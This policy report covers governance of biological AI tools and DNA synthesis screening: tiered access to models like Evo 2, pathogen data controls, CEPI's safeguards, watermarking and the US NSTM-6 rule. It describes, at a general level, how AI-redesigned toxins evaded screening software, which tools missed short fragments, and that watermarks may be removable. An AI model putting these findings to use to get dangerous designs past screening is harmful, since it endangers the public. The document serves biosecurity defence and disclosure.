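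| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The level depends on how useful a tool's abilities could be to someone who wanted to misuse it. Developers can compare their tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of biological tool. Carter and Butchello adapted the list from work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Three further factors can raise the level: training on new experimental data that is not public, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism.

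Evo 2 closely fits the example given for level 2. Under the framework, Arc could have let anyone use Evo 2 through its website but would have given the weights only to people who registered. Evo 2 might even belong at a higher level, since Carter and Butchello say that laboratory validation of novel designs may justify one, and the bacteriophage study validated designs from closely related models. Any classification made at release has the weakness that later experiments may show the tool belongs at a higher level, and a developer who has already published the weights can no longer restrict them.

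The checks on users become stricter with each level. At level 2, the host checks an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it confirms the person's identity more firmly, such as by video call or government identity card, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference appearances. At level 4, it also examines the project, perhaps by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello based these steps on the checks that DNA suppliers already run on customers, though the suppliers' checks are stricter for the most sensitive orders.

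After granting access, a host can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, and might ask further questions of someone who makes very many. When a developer hands over the full model, the licence should say whether the recipient can pass it on, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid this. A licence gives weaker control than an API, because it gives the developer grounds for complaint after a leak but does not bring the model back. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that developers could let users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads.

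All of this takes money and staff time, which university laboratories often lack. A laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to keep up even the simple checks at level 2. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for computing and for shared platforms that would host many tools and verify users for developers. Few developers have the expertise to rate their own tools, and most of the organisations in the case studies had rated theirs ad hoc.

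### Controlling the riskiest new data

A second proposal concerns the data that developers use to train biological models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026 by the law professor Doni Bloomfield and eleven co-authors, calls for restrictions on a narrow set of data about pathogens. One co-author, Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford, had also helped Arc with safety measures for Evo 2.

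The argument for controlling data is that good experimental data on dangerous viruses is scarce. It is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while computing power and programming skill are now widely available and AI keeps making them easier to come by. If a model's abilities depend on such data, controlling it may achieve more than trying to control everyone who could train a model.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe five Biosecurity Data Levels in their companion paper. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 is for data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and level 2 is for data about certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Levels 3 and 4 cover data on what makes viruses dangerous to people, and level 4 is only for variants more dangerous than those found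 in nature.

Access to level 1 data would require registration and leave a record of who had used it. At level 2 users would need to prove their identity more thoroughly, and at level 3 they would need approval for each use. Data at the top two levels would stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers can run their own programs on the data but cannot take it away. The operators check any results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems for patients' records, including OpenSAFELY in England. If someone trains a model on very hazardous data inside a trusted research environment, the operators should stop the raw weights from leaving.

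The restrictions would apply only to new data. This leaves a large gap, because much virus data is already public, but it is realistic. Like Evo 2's weights, a dataset that thousands of laboratories have copied can't be recalled.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would use the board's clear rules to classify their data before starting to collect it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. These details address complaints about an existing scheme, in which NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and researchers have little chance of appealing. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, who fall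 outside many American research policies.

During a serious outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because fast sharing saves lives. This exception is sensible, but it can't be reversed, because other people will still have copies of the published data when the outbreak ends. The board would therefore need to decide in advance how much data to release in an outbreak.

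Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data on how viruses behave, as well as their genetic sequences, to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Some existing models make useful predictions from sequences alone. If future models can generalise well from such data, the levels would need revising, and controls on a narrow set of new experiments would protect much less.

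If the assumption holds, limiting access to the data that would make a model dangerous would give developers less reason to worry about publishing weights. In that respect, the proposal would suit an open project like Evo 2 better than rules on the models themselves.

### Know your scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes applying the approach of banks' "know your customer" rules to biological AI. Those rules require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper argues that software cannot reliably identify harmful new proteins or genomes. Comparing a design with known pathogens helps, but a novel design may resemble none of them. The paper therefore favors judging whether the user is trustworthy, which it considers easier.

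Under their scheme, scientists would apply for access through a university, company or research institute, which would confirm their identity and vouch for their purpose. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust and set higher standards for more capable tools. It would refuse anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. Independent researchers could find an institution to sponsor them.

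The host would then compare what people do with what they said they would do. Suppose a scientist working on influenza vaccines generates sequences similar to viral proteins. The system would flag them, a reviewer would see that they fit the project, and the work would continue. The same output from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, would lead to a closer look. The host would also watch for patterns that build up over months, and a person would decide whether to suspend an account.

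The main penalty is loss of access. Hosts would share lists of those they had excluded, so that a banned user couldn't move to another platform. An institution that kept vouching for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. That risk gives institutions a strong reason to be careful, but it could also make them too cautious about sponsoring outsiders, from whom they have little to gain. A mistaken entry on a shared list would shut a scientist out everywhere, yet Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each host.

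Feldman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the scheme immediately through their terms of service, without new laws. They also accept that a hostile state could set up a false institution and that a patient insider might escape notice. Most important for Evo 2, the scheme does not cover models that people run on their own computers. Feldman and colleagues conclude that it can apply only to tools that are not open source, and suggest that the US government could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable ones on hosted services.

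### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, is trying to build managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine from the start. The Engine is an AI platform meant to speed up making a vaccine against a new disease, from tracking the pathogen to applying for regulatory approval. AI agents would plan and carry out many of the steps. Carter and Olsen describe the safeguards in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. Sarah Carter, who advises CEPI on biosecurity, also co-wrote the NTI framework, and the two plans are very similar.

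The engine's users will include public health officials, vaccine manufacturers, researchers and the people who supply its data and tools. CEPI plans to grade the data and tools by how much harm they could do if misused, and to check users more strictly as the risk rises. For example, an official tracking an outbreak might need only basic verification, while a scientist requesting a high-risk design tool would face much stricter checks. Users who need the full range of functions will sign legal agreements with CEPI or its partners.

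CEPI would need many of these controls even without concerns about weapons, because the engine will hold human genomes, clinical trial results and companies' private designs, all of which require limits on access. Biosecurity checks can use the same accounts and contracts, which makes them cheaper than a separate system and probably less irritating to users.

Besides managed access, CEPI plans strong cybersecurity, a design that leaves data with separate holders instead of pooling it, and guardrails for individual models. Another AI agent could monitor the whole system and flag possible risks. RAND is studying how someone might misuse the engine so that CEPI can decide which protections matter most. The charity Sentinel Bio is also a partner in the safety work.

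The hardest problem is deciding whom to trust across many countries. CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office discussed it at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants said that decisions about who is legitimate should take account of local circumstances, and that the people overseeing them should be representative and trusted. CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria fixed in advance. These aims conflict, because a criterion easy to apply everywhere, such as a list of publications, will exclude some competent people in places where few scientists publish, and an epidemic would leave little time to argue about exceptions.

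Technical development of the engine has only just begun, so it's too early to know whether any of this works. CEPI can change its access rules for everyone if the first version turns out to be too loose or too strict, an advantage that Arc gave up.

### The case for openness

Many biologists would regard all these controls as a step backwards. Science depends on researchers checking each other's results, and an open model lets them examine the weights and data, repeat the tests and build on the model. One group has already made a related model, Evo2HiC, which accounts for how DNA folds inside the cell and runs about 500 times faster than Evo 2. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an article marking the model's publication in Nature, presents such work as a benefit of open and collaborative science.

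Carter and Butchello reply that reviewers and other scientists can have the full model at any risk level if they need it to reproduce or develop the work. A host should accept these reasons as legitimate wherever possible. Scientists who request access and pass the checks can then still reproduce the work. Managed access also makes publishing harder, because most journals and many funders require open data and tools. One US national laboratory in the case studies had kept a model of epidemics private and found few journals that would accept papers based on it.

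Open weights are also free, which should help scientists in poorer countries. Supporters of managed access have a stronger reply here. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and technical skill, so a free download may be useless to a small laboratory. A hosted version with a simple interface would do the computing for it. But checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, human judgement instead of automatic rules, and free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

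Users can also lose access to a hosted tool. Foreign scientists who relied on Anthropic's leading models lost access overnight in June 2026 because of an American order, which could not happen with an open model like Evo 2. Some of NTI's interviewees expected that a platform run by the US government would put off users abroad. One added that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Users may trust an international host such as CEPI more, but it would still have to obey the law wherever it keeps its computers.

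Defensive research is a third reason for openness, because many of the tools that worry biosecurity experts could also help to design vaccines or anticipate how a virus will change. All three proposals would let vetted scientists keep using these tools, but whether that is enough depends on who gets vetted. The policy researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) warn in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that a narrow definition of a trusted user would favour prestige and government connections. They would first give access to people whose work reduces risk, such as diagnostic laboratories, biosafety officers and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks.

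University scientists have less to gain from managed access than the proposals assume. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities only recently began to give credit for open software. Most committees would not give a restricted release the same credit, and the developer would have to keep paying to host it. Without money or recognition from funders and universities, many academic developers will probably keep publishing their weights.

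Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a developer who is unsure about a new tool can host it first, let outside experts examine it, and publish the weights later if the experts find nothing alarming. Trump and colleagues would use the delay to prepare for release, for example by giving DNA suppliers time to update their screening. They also warn that companies could use it to protect their own interests, so they would require independent audits and published criteria for ending the delay.

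As of August 2026, such precautions were still largely voluntary in the United States. "Currently we're running on a lot of goodwill," Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio told Scientific American. None of the proposals would affect the copies of Evo 2 already in circulation. But anyone who wants to make a virus or protein designed with one of those copies still needs the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from a supplier who can check the order.

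## A test of DNA order screening against AI-designed proteins, and its repair

A protein designed on a computer cannot harm anyone until somebody makes it, so a DNA supplier can stop a dangerous design by checking the order. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in the journal Science that the software behind these checks had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. By then the software's developers had updated it to catch nearly all of them.

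### Why the DNA order is a useful checkpoint

Cells build proteins by following instructions in DNA, so a scientist who wants a new protein orders DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier paper from the Microsoft-led project, describes DNA synthesis as a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into something physical. The same screening applies whether the design came from a hosted chatbot, a downloaded copy of Evo 2 or a person working without AI, so it can offer some protection even when a developer has lost control of a model.

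There are also far fewer DNA suppliers than people with computers. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies and countries supply the complex genes, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report by the Washington think tank IFP. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It thinks partial coverage can work as long as attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen.

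The check has to be quick. Short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

### How screening works

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced a common approach to screening in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations a year later. As of June 2026, most screening was still voluntary and standards varied between suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026).

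Screening software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", mainly from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flags the order for further review if it is similar enough to one of them. The software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes these comparisons as the foundation of current oversight. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that many systems also search a much larger database that includes harmless sequences, and flag an order only if its closest match is a sequence of concern.

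A supplier may still fill a flagged order. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus. The supplier considers who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. These checks are a separate safeguard from sequence screening, and they matter most when the supplier can't decide from the sequence alone.

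Even compiling the database is difficult, because governments do not organise their lists of dangerous agents by sequence. The industry consortium therefore maintains a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should detect.

This screening assumes that a dangerous sequence will look like one already in the database. That was reasonable when people obtained dangerous proteins mainly by copying them from nature. AI design tools have weakened the assumption because they can propose proteins that resemble nothing in the database.

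### The test

The project grew out of a case study that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was working on in late 2023 for a biosecurity workshop. He and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its shape, and perhaps its effect, while escaping detection. They compared this to paraphrasing a sentence. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped them with a first test on a single toxin. Most of the redesigned versions might have passed screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

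The team then extended the test to 72 proteins, mostly toxins, with a few from viruses. It generated about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and sent them to four developers of screening software. The software flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the AI versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues concluded in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that the existing software could not reliably detect such sequences.

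Science News reported that the software missed only about 3% of the variants after its developers updated it. Wittmann and colleagues emphasise the improvement in detecting variants more likely to work like the natural protein. These matter most, since a design that doesn't work is harmless even if a supplier ships it.

A miss rate of 3% is better than it may sound, because a flag can lead a supplier to look more closely at the customer. If the software had an independent 3% chance of missing each variant, someone who ordered two of them would have a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one flag:

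1 − 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9991.

The real figure would probably be lower, because variants that escape detection are likely to share features. Still, a DNA customer who tries repeatedly runs a growing risk of discovery, provided that the supplier investigates the orders it flags.

### Private disclosure and the update

Horvitz's team treated the weakness as a "zero-day", the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Security researchers normally report such a flaw privately and publish it only after the software's makers have fixed it. The team consulted Microsoft's security staff about how to do this, then worked confidentially for ten months with suppliers, software developers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers.

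Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped the team decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. A preprint followed in December 2024 and the Science paper ten months later. Horvitz said the team had delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted.

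Until the updates arrived, secrecy was the main protection against anyone exploiting the flaw the team had found. An outsider could still have found it using the same public tools. But publishing at once would have revealed the flaw to everyone before suppliers could fix it, and nobody could have withdrawn the information.

The repair resembled an over-the-air recall of a car. The team knew who made the screening software, those companies could change it, and suppliers could install the new version without asking their customers to do anything. Horvitz imagined screening tools receiving regular patches in the background, as Windows computers do. The repair differed from the Tesla camera recall mainly in being slower, since Tesla had a corrected version ready within a day.

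An update to screening software affects only later orders, not DNA that a supplier has already shipped. That DNA may by then be in a customer's freezer or inside living cells that copy it each time they divide. Ten months is more than forty times as long as a gene takes to arrive, so a customer who had found the weakness early could have received many deliveries before the repair. Microsoft describes the work as finding weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

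Suppliers that keep records could partly make up for this by running old orders through the new software. If they found a suspicious one, they could contact the customer or alert the authorities. The records would help them trace the material, much as ownership records help car makers find recalled vehicles, but they would still have to find the material and any copies to get it all back.

### Restricted access to the data

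The study's data and methods could help someone repeat the evasion. Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted more withheld.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the form of managed access the team settled on. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the restricted material. It sorts the data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

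The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify material if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently, which avoids the funding shortage that makes managed access hard for many university laboratories. Horvitz believes Science was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

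Most readers now have to take part of the evidence on trust, which is a fair objection to restricting science. The tiers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because sceptical biologists can apply to see the data only if they identify themselves.

### What computer tests leave unknown

The team didn't make any of the 76,000 designs in a laboratory. They used a program that predicts protein shapes to estimate which ones might work, but a protein can have roughly the right shape and still not function. The share of variants that the screening software missed therefore can't be converted into a probability of harm. The remaining 3% might all be useless, or a few might be dangerous.

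Making the designs to find out would have meant producing what screening is supposed to prevent. A separate group, which included Wittmann, avoided this by testing the whole process with harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the AI tools it tested may not be able to change a protein enough that updated software misses it while keeping the protein working. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite this as further reassurance in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, though they expect screening based on resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve.

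The harmless proteins are only stand-ins for dangerous ones, which might tolerate changes better or worse. The laboratory results also apply only to the tools the group used. A year later, OpenAI's general-purpose models could design proteins that showed signs of binding their targets in the laboratory, so the reassuring results need to be rechecked regularly with newer tools.

One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre thought it important that researchers had recognised the problem early. The expert thought it would be harder to predict which future synthetic proteins could be dangerous, including those created by accident.

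### The test with short fragments

In July 2026 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published a second test, of orders for short DNA fragments. A fragment contains less information than a whole gene, so it is harder to tell whether the fragment came from something dangerous.

They took 5,505 sequences from the first project, nearly all of them AI-redesigned, and divided them on a computer into about 700,000 fragments of eight different lengths. To measure false alarms, they did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. The same four developers' tools, all recently updated, then examined the fragments. The results differed considerably:

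| Developer | Result on fragments |
|---|---|
| First | About as good as on whole sequences, except at the very shortest lengths |
| Second | About as good as on whole sequences, except at the very shortest lengths |
| Third | Missed more dangerous sequences, especially as the fragments got shorter; a newer version did better |
| Fourth | Wrongly flagged many harmless sequences at every length; a newer version did better |

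Without further changes, the first two tools exceeded the US federal guidance for screening software at the time. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the tools they tested would still be likely to flag orders from even a determined attacker.

They counted a sequence as caught if a tool flagged at least one of its fragments. This is sensible for security, because one suspicious fragment is enough reason to look at the whole order, and it gives the software many chances to succeed. Suppose that a gene produces 30 fragments and that a tool has only a 10% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. It would still catch the gene about 96% of the time:

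1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a tool wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless fragments, it would flag about 26% of harmless genes divided into 30 pieces. A supplier would have to review about a quarter of such orders by hand or start ignoring the warnings. The fourth tool's mistakes therefore matter, even though they erred on the side of caution.

The test also favoured the tools, because Wittmann and colleagues included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged as whole sequences in the first study. The results therefore show how much detection worsens when a recognisable sequence is split into pieces, but they reveal little about designs that two or more tools had missed even when whole.

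All four tools flagged fewer fragments as the fragments became less like their natural counterparts. If AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, the existing software will stop being effective. Wittmann and colleagues think that current design models largely cannot do this. They want developers to build software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use, and a short fragment may not contain enough information for a prediction. Suppliers would probably also need to consider the customer and the customer's other orders.

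The data from this study are also available only through IBBIS.

### A watermark for AI-designed proteins

A different approach is to mark the designs that come from trustworthy tools. In *SynthID Bio*, Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) announced a set of watermarking methods that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had developed for biology. The watermark is a hidden pattern in a protein's sequence of amino acids, the units it is made of. An algorithm creates the pattern by adjusting some of the amino acids, and a DNA supplier with the right key can check whether the pattern is there and whether it matches what the customer has said about the design.

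A watermark could help with orders that match nothing in the database. Screeners could once assume that an unfamiliar sequence came from an undiscovered natural organism, but now it may have come from an AI tool, and investigating it by hand can delay research. A watermark would show that the sequence came from a tool with safeguards against misuse. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a signal that a sequence is likely to be safe.

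Altering amino acids could easily have spoiled the proteins, so DeepMind ran laboratory tests on binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target. For three targets, the watermarked designs succeeded as often as unmarked ones and attached just as strongly, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*. With researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, DeepMind also added the watermark to Evo 2 and used it to mark the genome of a virus that infects bacteria. The marked viruses worked in early tests. The results are encouraging for a proof of concept, but three targets are a small sample of what proteins do.

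DeepMind also modified its structure-prediction model, AlphaFold 3, so that the shapes it predicts carry a mark. Because the change is in the model's weights, everyone who runs that version gets marked results. Public databases could use the marks to identify artificial entries that contributors have mislabelled.

DeepMind acknowledges that making the watermark resistant to deliberate tampering is an unsolved problem. Outside experts warned that the AI technology that adds a watermark can also remove it, according to Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*. Removing the watermark would defeat an attempt to trace a design to its source. It would help an attacker much less if a supplier used the watermark only to speed up trusted orders. In that case, a forged watermark would be the greater concern.

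A more basic limit is that not every sequence will have a watermark. A tool adds one only if its developer has built that in, and the copies of Evo 2 that people downloaded before 2026 do not. Natural sequences and those that scientists design by other means have no watermark either, so a supplier can't treat its absence as evidence of bad intent. A watermark shows which tool designed a protein but not what the protein does, and a tool's safeguards can fail, so a supplier would still have to compare a marked sequence with the database and check who had ordered it.

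## The US policy on DNA synthesis screening, November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The policy, NSTM-6, replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. It adds government testing of the screening software and penalties for scientists who break the rules. But it does not apply to buyers without federal money, and Congress has not passed the bills that would cover them.

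### From voluntary screening to a federal rule

American screening began as a private initiative. In 2002 scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis, which showed that others could misuse the technology. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

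Concern about AI led to the first federal screening requirement. President Biden's executive order on AI directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, which it released on 29 April 2024. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI so that synthetic biology could benefit from it.

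The framework made federal life sciences funding conditional on institutions buying only from suppliers that screen. OSTP planned for suppliers to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more from 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the planned start of the first stage, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order, as Rutgers University quoted it to its researchers, required the new version to take "a commonsense approach" and encourage verifiable screening. It also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding.

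OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page on a federal health preparedness site, still said that a replacement was coming. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) released a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules for DNA synthesis and what further authority it needed from Congress.

Screening of DNA sequences as short as 50 nucleotides was due to begin in October 2026, but under the new timetable it becomes fully compulsory a year later. The delay matters more than it would for an ordinary product rule because a supplier may be unable to recover DNA it has already shipped. However, the new system is stricter than the one it replaces.

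### What the policy requires

NSTM-6 applies to recipients of federal life sciences funding and to their subrecipients, such as a second university that carries out part of a funded project. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from what the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years to qualify.

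The Department of Health and Human Services will keep a public list of these suppliers, in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that a DNA maker, an equipment manufacturer and an outside vendor can meet the requirements separately or together. That should help small suppliers, which could hire a screening company instead of building their own system.

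The threshold of 50 nucleotides is low. Each group of three nucleotides specifies one amino acid, so 50 nucleotides encode at most 16 amino acids, compared with 66 under the earlier threshold of 200. A lower threshold brings more orders under screening, but shorter sequences are harder to judge. The best tools in Microsoft's fragment test still performed well on all but the shortest pieces.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards for screening and for verifying screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. Until now the industry has maintained its own shared database.

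If researchers find a dangerous sequence missing from the common list, NIST can correct the list once and every verified screener can use the correction. But until then, every screener that relies only on the official list has the same gap. Suppliers could reduce this risk by also continuing to use their own databases.

NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, testing them as an attacker might. Under the 2024 framework, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Testing is a clear improvement, but even catching 300 test sequences in a row would show only that a screener probably misses fewer than one in a hundred sequences like those tested. NIST will have to keep adding new sequences to the test as AI design tools improve.

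The main changes from the earlier framework are these:

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof of good screening | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Verification by NIST |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Screeners and suppliers |
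| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale and on each job they run |

The policy penalizes buyers. An institution that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so an institution that takes federal money while ignoring the rules risks legal action. NTI points out that these penalties are much of the difference between the new policy and the old one.

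### One order under the new rules

Suppose a university biologist uses a federal grant to order a 900-nucleotide gene in late October 2027. The biologist must first choose a supplier from the public list. The supplier confirms the biologist's identity and sends the sequence to a verified screener, which compares it with the sequences of concern.

Screening will not flag most genes. In those cases, the supplier makes the DNA, ships it and keeps a record of the order and its dealings with the customer until at least October 2035.

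If the software flags the gene, the screener reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Meanwhile, the supplier investigates the customer and the purpose of the order. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the biologist working on a vaccine. If the supplier cannot resolve its concerns, it files its own report.

NIST still has to standardise the procedures and deadlines for these reports. The deadlines will matter because a gene usually arrives in about a week. A report made before shipping can prevent the harm, but one made a month later can only help the police find a customer who may already have copied the DNA.

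Direct reporting could also produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, if verified screeners handled a million orders a year and flagged one in 200, the authorities would receive 5,000 reports, or about 14 a day, nearly all about legitimate research. Investigators who receive thousands of harmless reports may become slow to notice a serious one, so the software's accuracy affects the police as well as the suppliers.

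The records are useful even when nobody suspected anything at the time. If NIST adds a sequence to its list in 2030, a supplier could search its old orders for that sequence and find out who received the DNA.

### Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Its owner doesn't need to order DNA from a company, so the usual screening of orders doesn't happen. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further by requiring them to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

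This requires approval before every action, as with a human in the loop, except that software usually gives the approval. A manufacturer that checked customers only at the time of sale would have no control over a machine after the buyer resold it or a new employee began using it.

The rules apply only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about the many older ones that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on a report in Science.

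Such a buyback would be a voluntary recall and would probably leave many machines in use, since even free, compulsory car recalls reach only about 73% of vehicles on average. A laboratory with a working synthesiser has less reason to respond than a car owner, unless the manufacturer offers a good price or a better machine.

### Buyers without federal funding

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier, which is the largest gap in the policy. By one estimate, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Executive Order 14292 was meant to cover this research. NSTM-6 says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and provides no means of enforcement.

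The 25% figure is a poor measure of the remaining danger because it describes the share of research. Screening is meant to stop the rare customer who intends harm, and that person doesn't need a federal grant. The policy will therefore mainly regulate buyers who already work under some institutional oversight.

The policy could still protect indirectly against buyers it does not cover. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the policy, hopes it will lead DNA companies to screen all their customers. This seems likely at large suppliers, because a company that has already paid for a verified screener can check private orders at little extra cost, and keeping separate procedures for customers with and without grants might be more work than screening everyone. Suppliers with only private customers have no such incentive, and NTI doubts that a rule based on funding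 can ever close that gap.

Sentinel Bio, the charity that supports CEPI's safety work, wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to be screening both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). NIST's testing should help with the second goal, but the first depends largely on companies that NSTM-6 does not reach.

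The charity also wants to make it hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This goal is hard to reconcile with a public list of Adherent Suppliers, although scientists who risk losing their funding need one. If the law required every supplier to screen, an attacker would learn much less from the list.

### The open letter and the bills in Congress

On 3 June 2026 scientists, business leaders and former officials called on Congress in an open letter to make screening and record keeping mandatory. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a Washington think tank that helped to organise the letter. National security experts and former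 White House officials also signed, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, also signed. She argued that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills, and so spreads knowledge that once took years to acquire. For the AI companies, mandatory screening would add a layer of protection outside their own products. If a jailbreak got past a chatbot's classifiers, the user would still need to obtain the DNA. Screening would also cost the AI companies almost nothing, since the DNA companies would do the work, so their support is less telling than the DNA makers' support.

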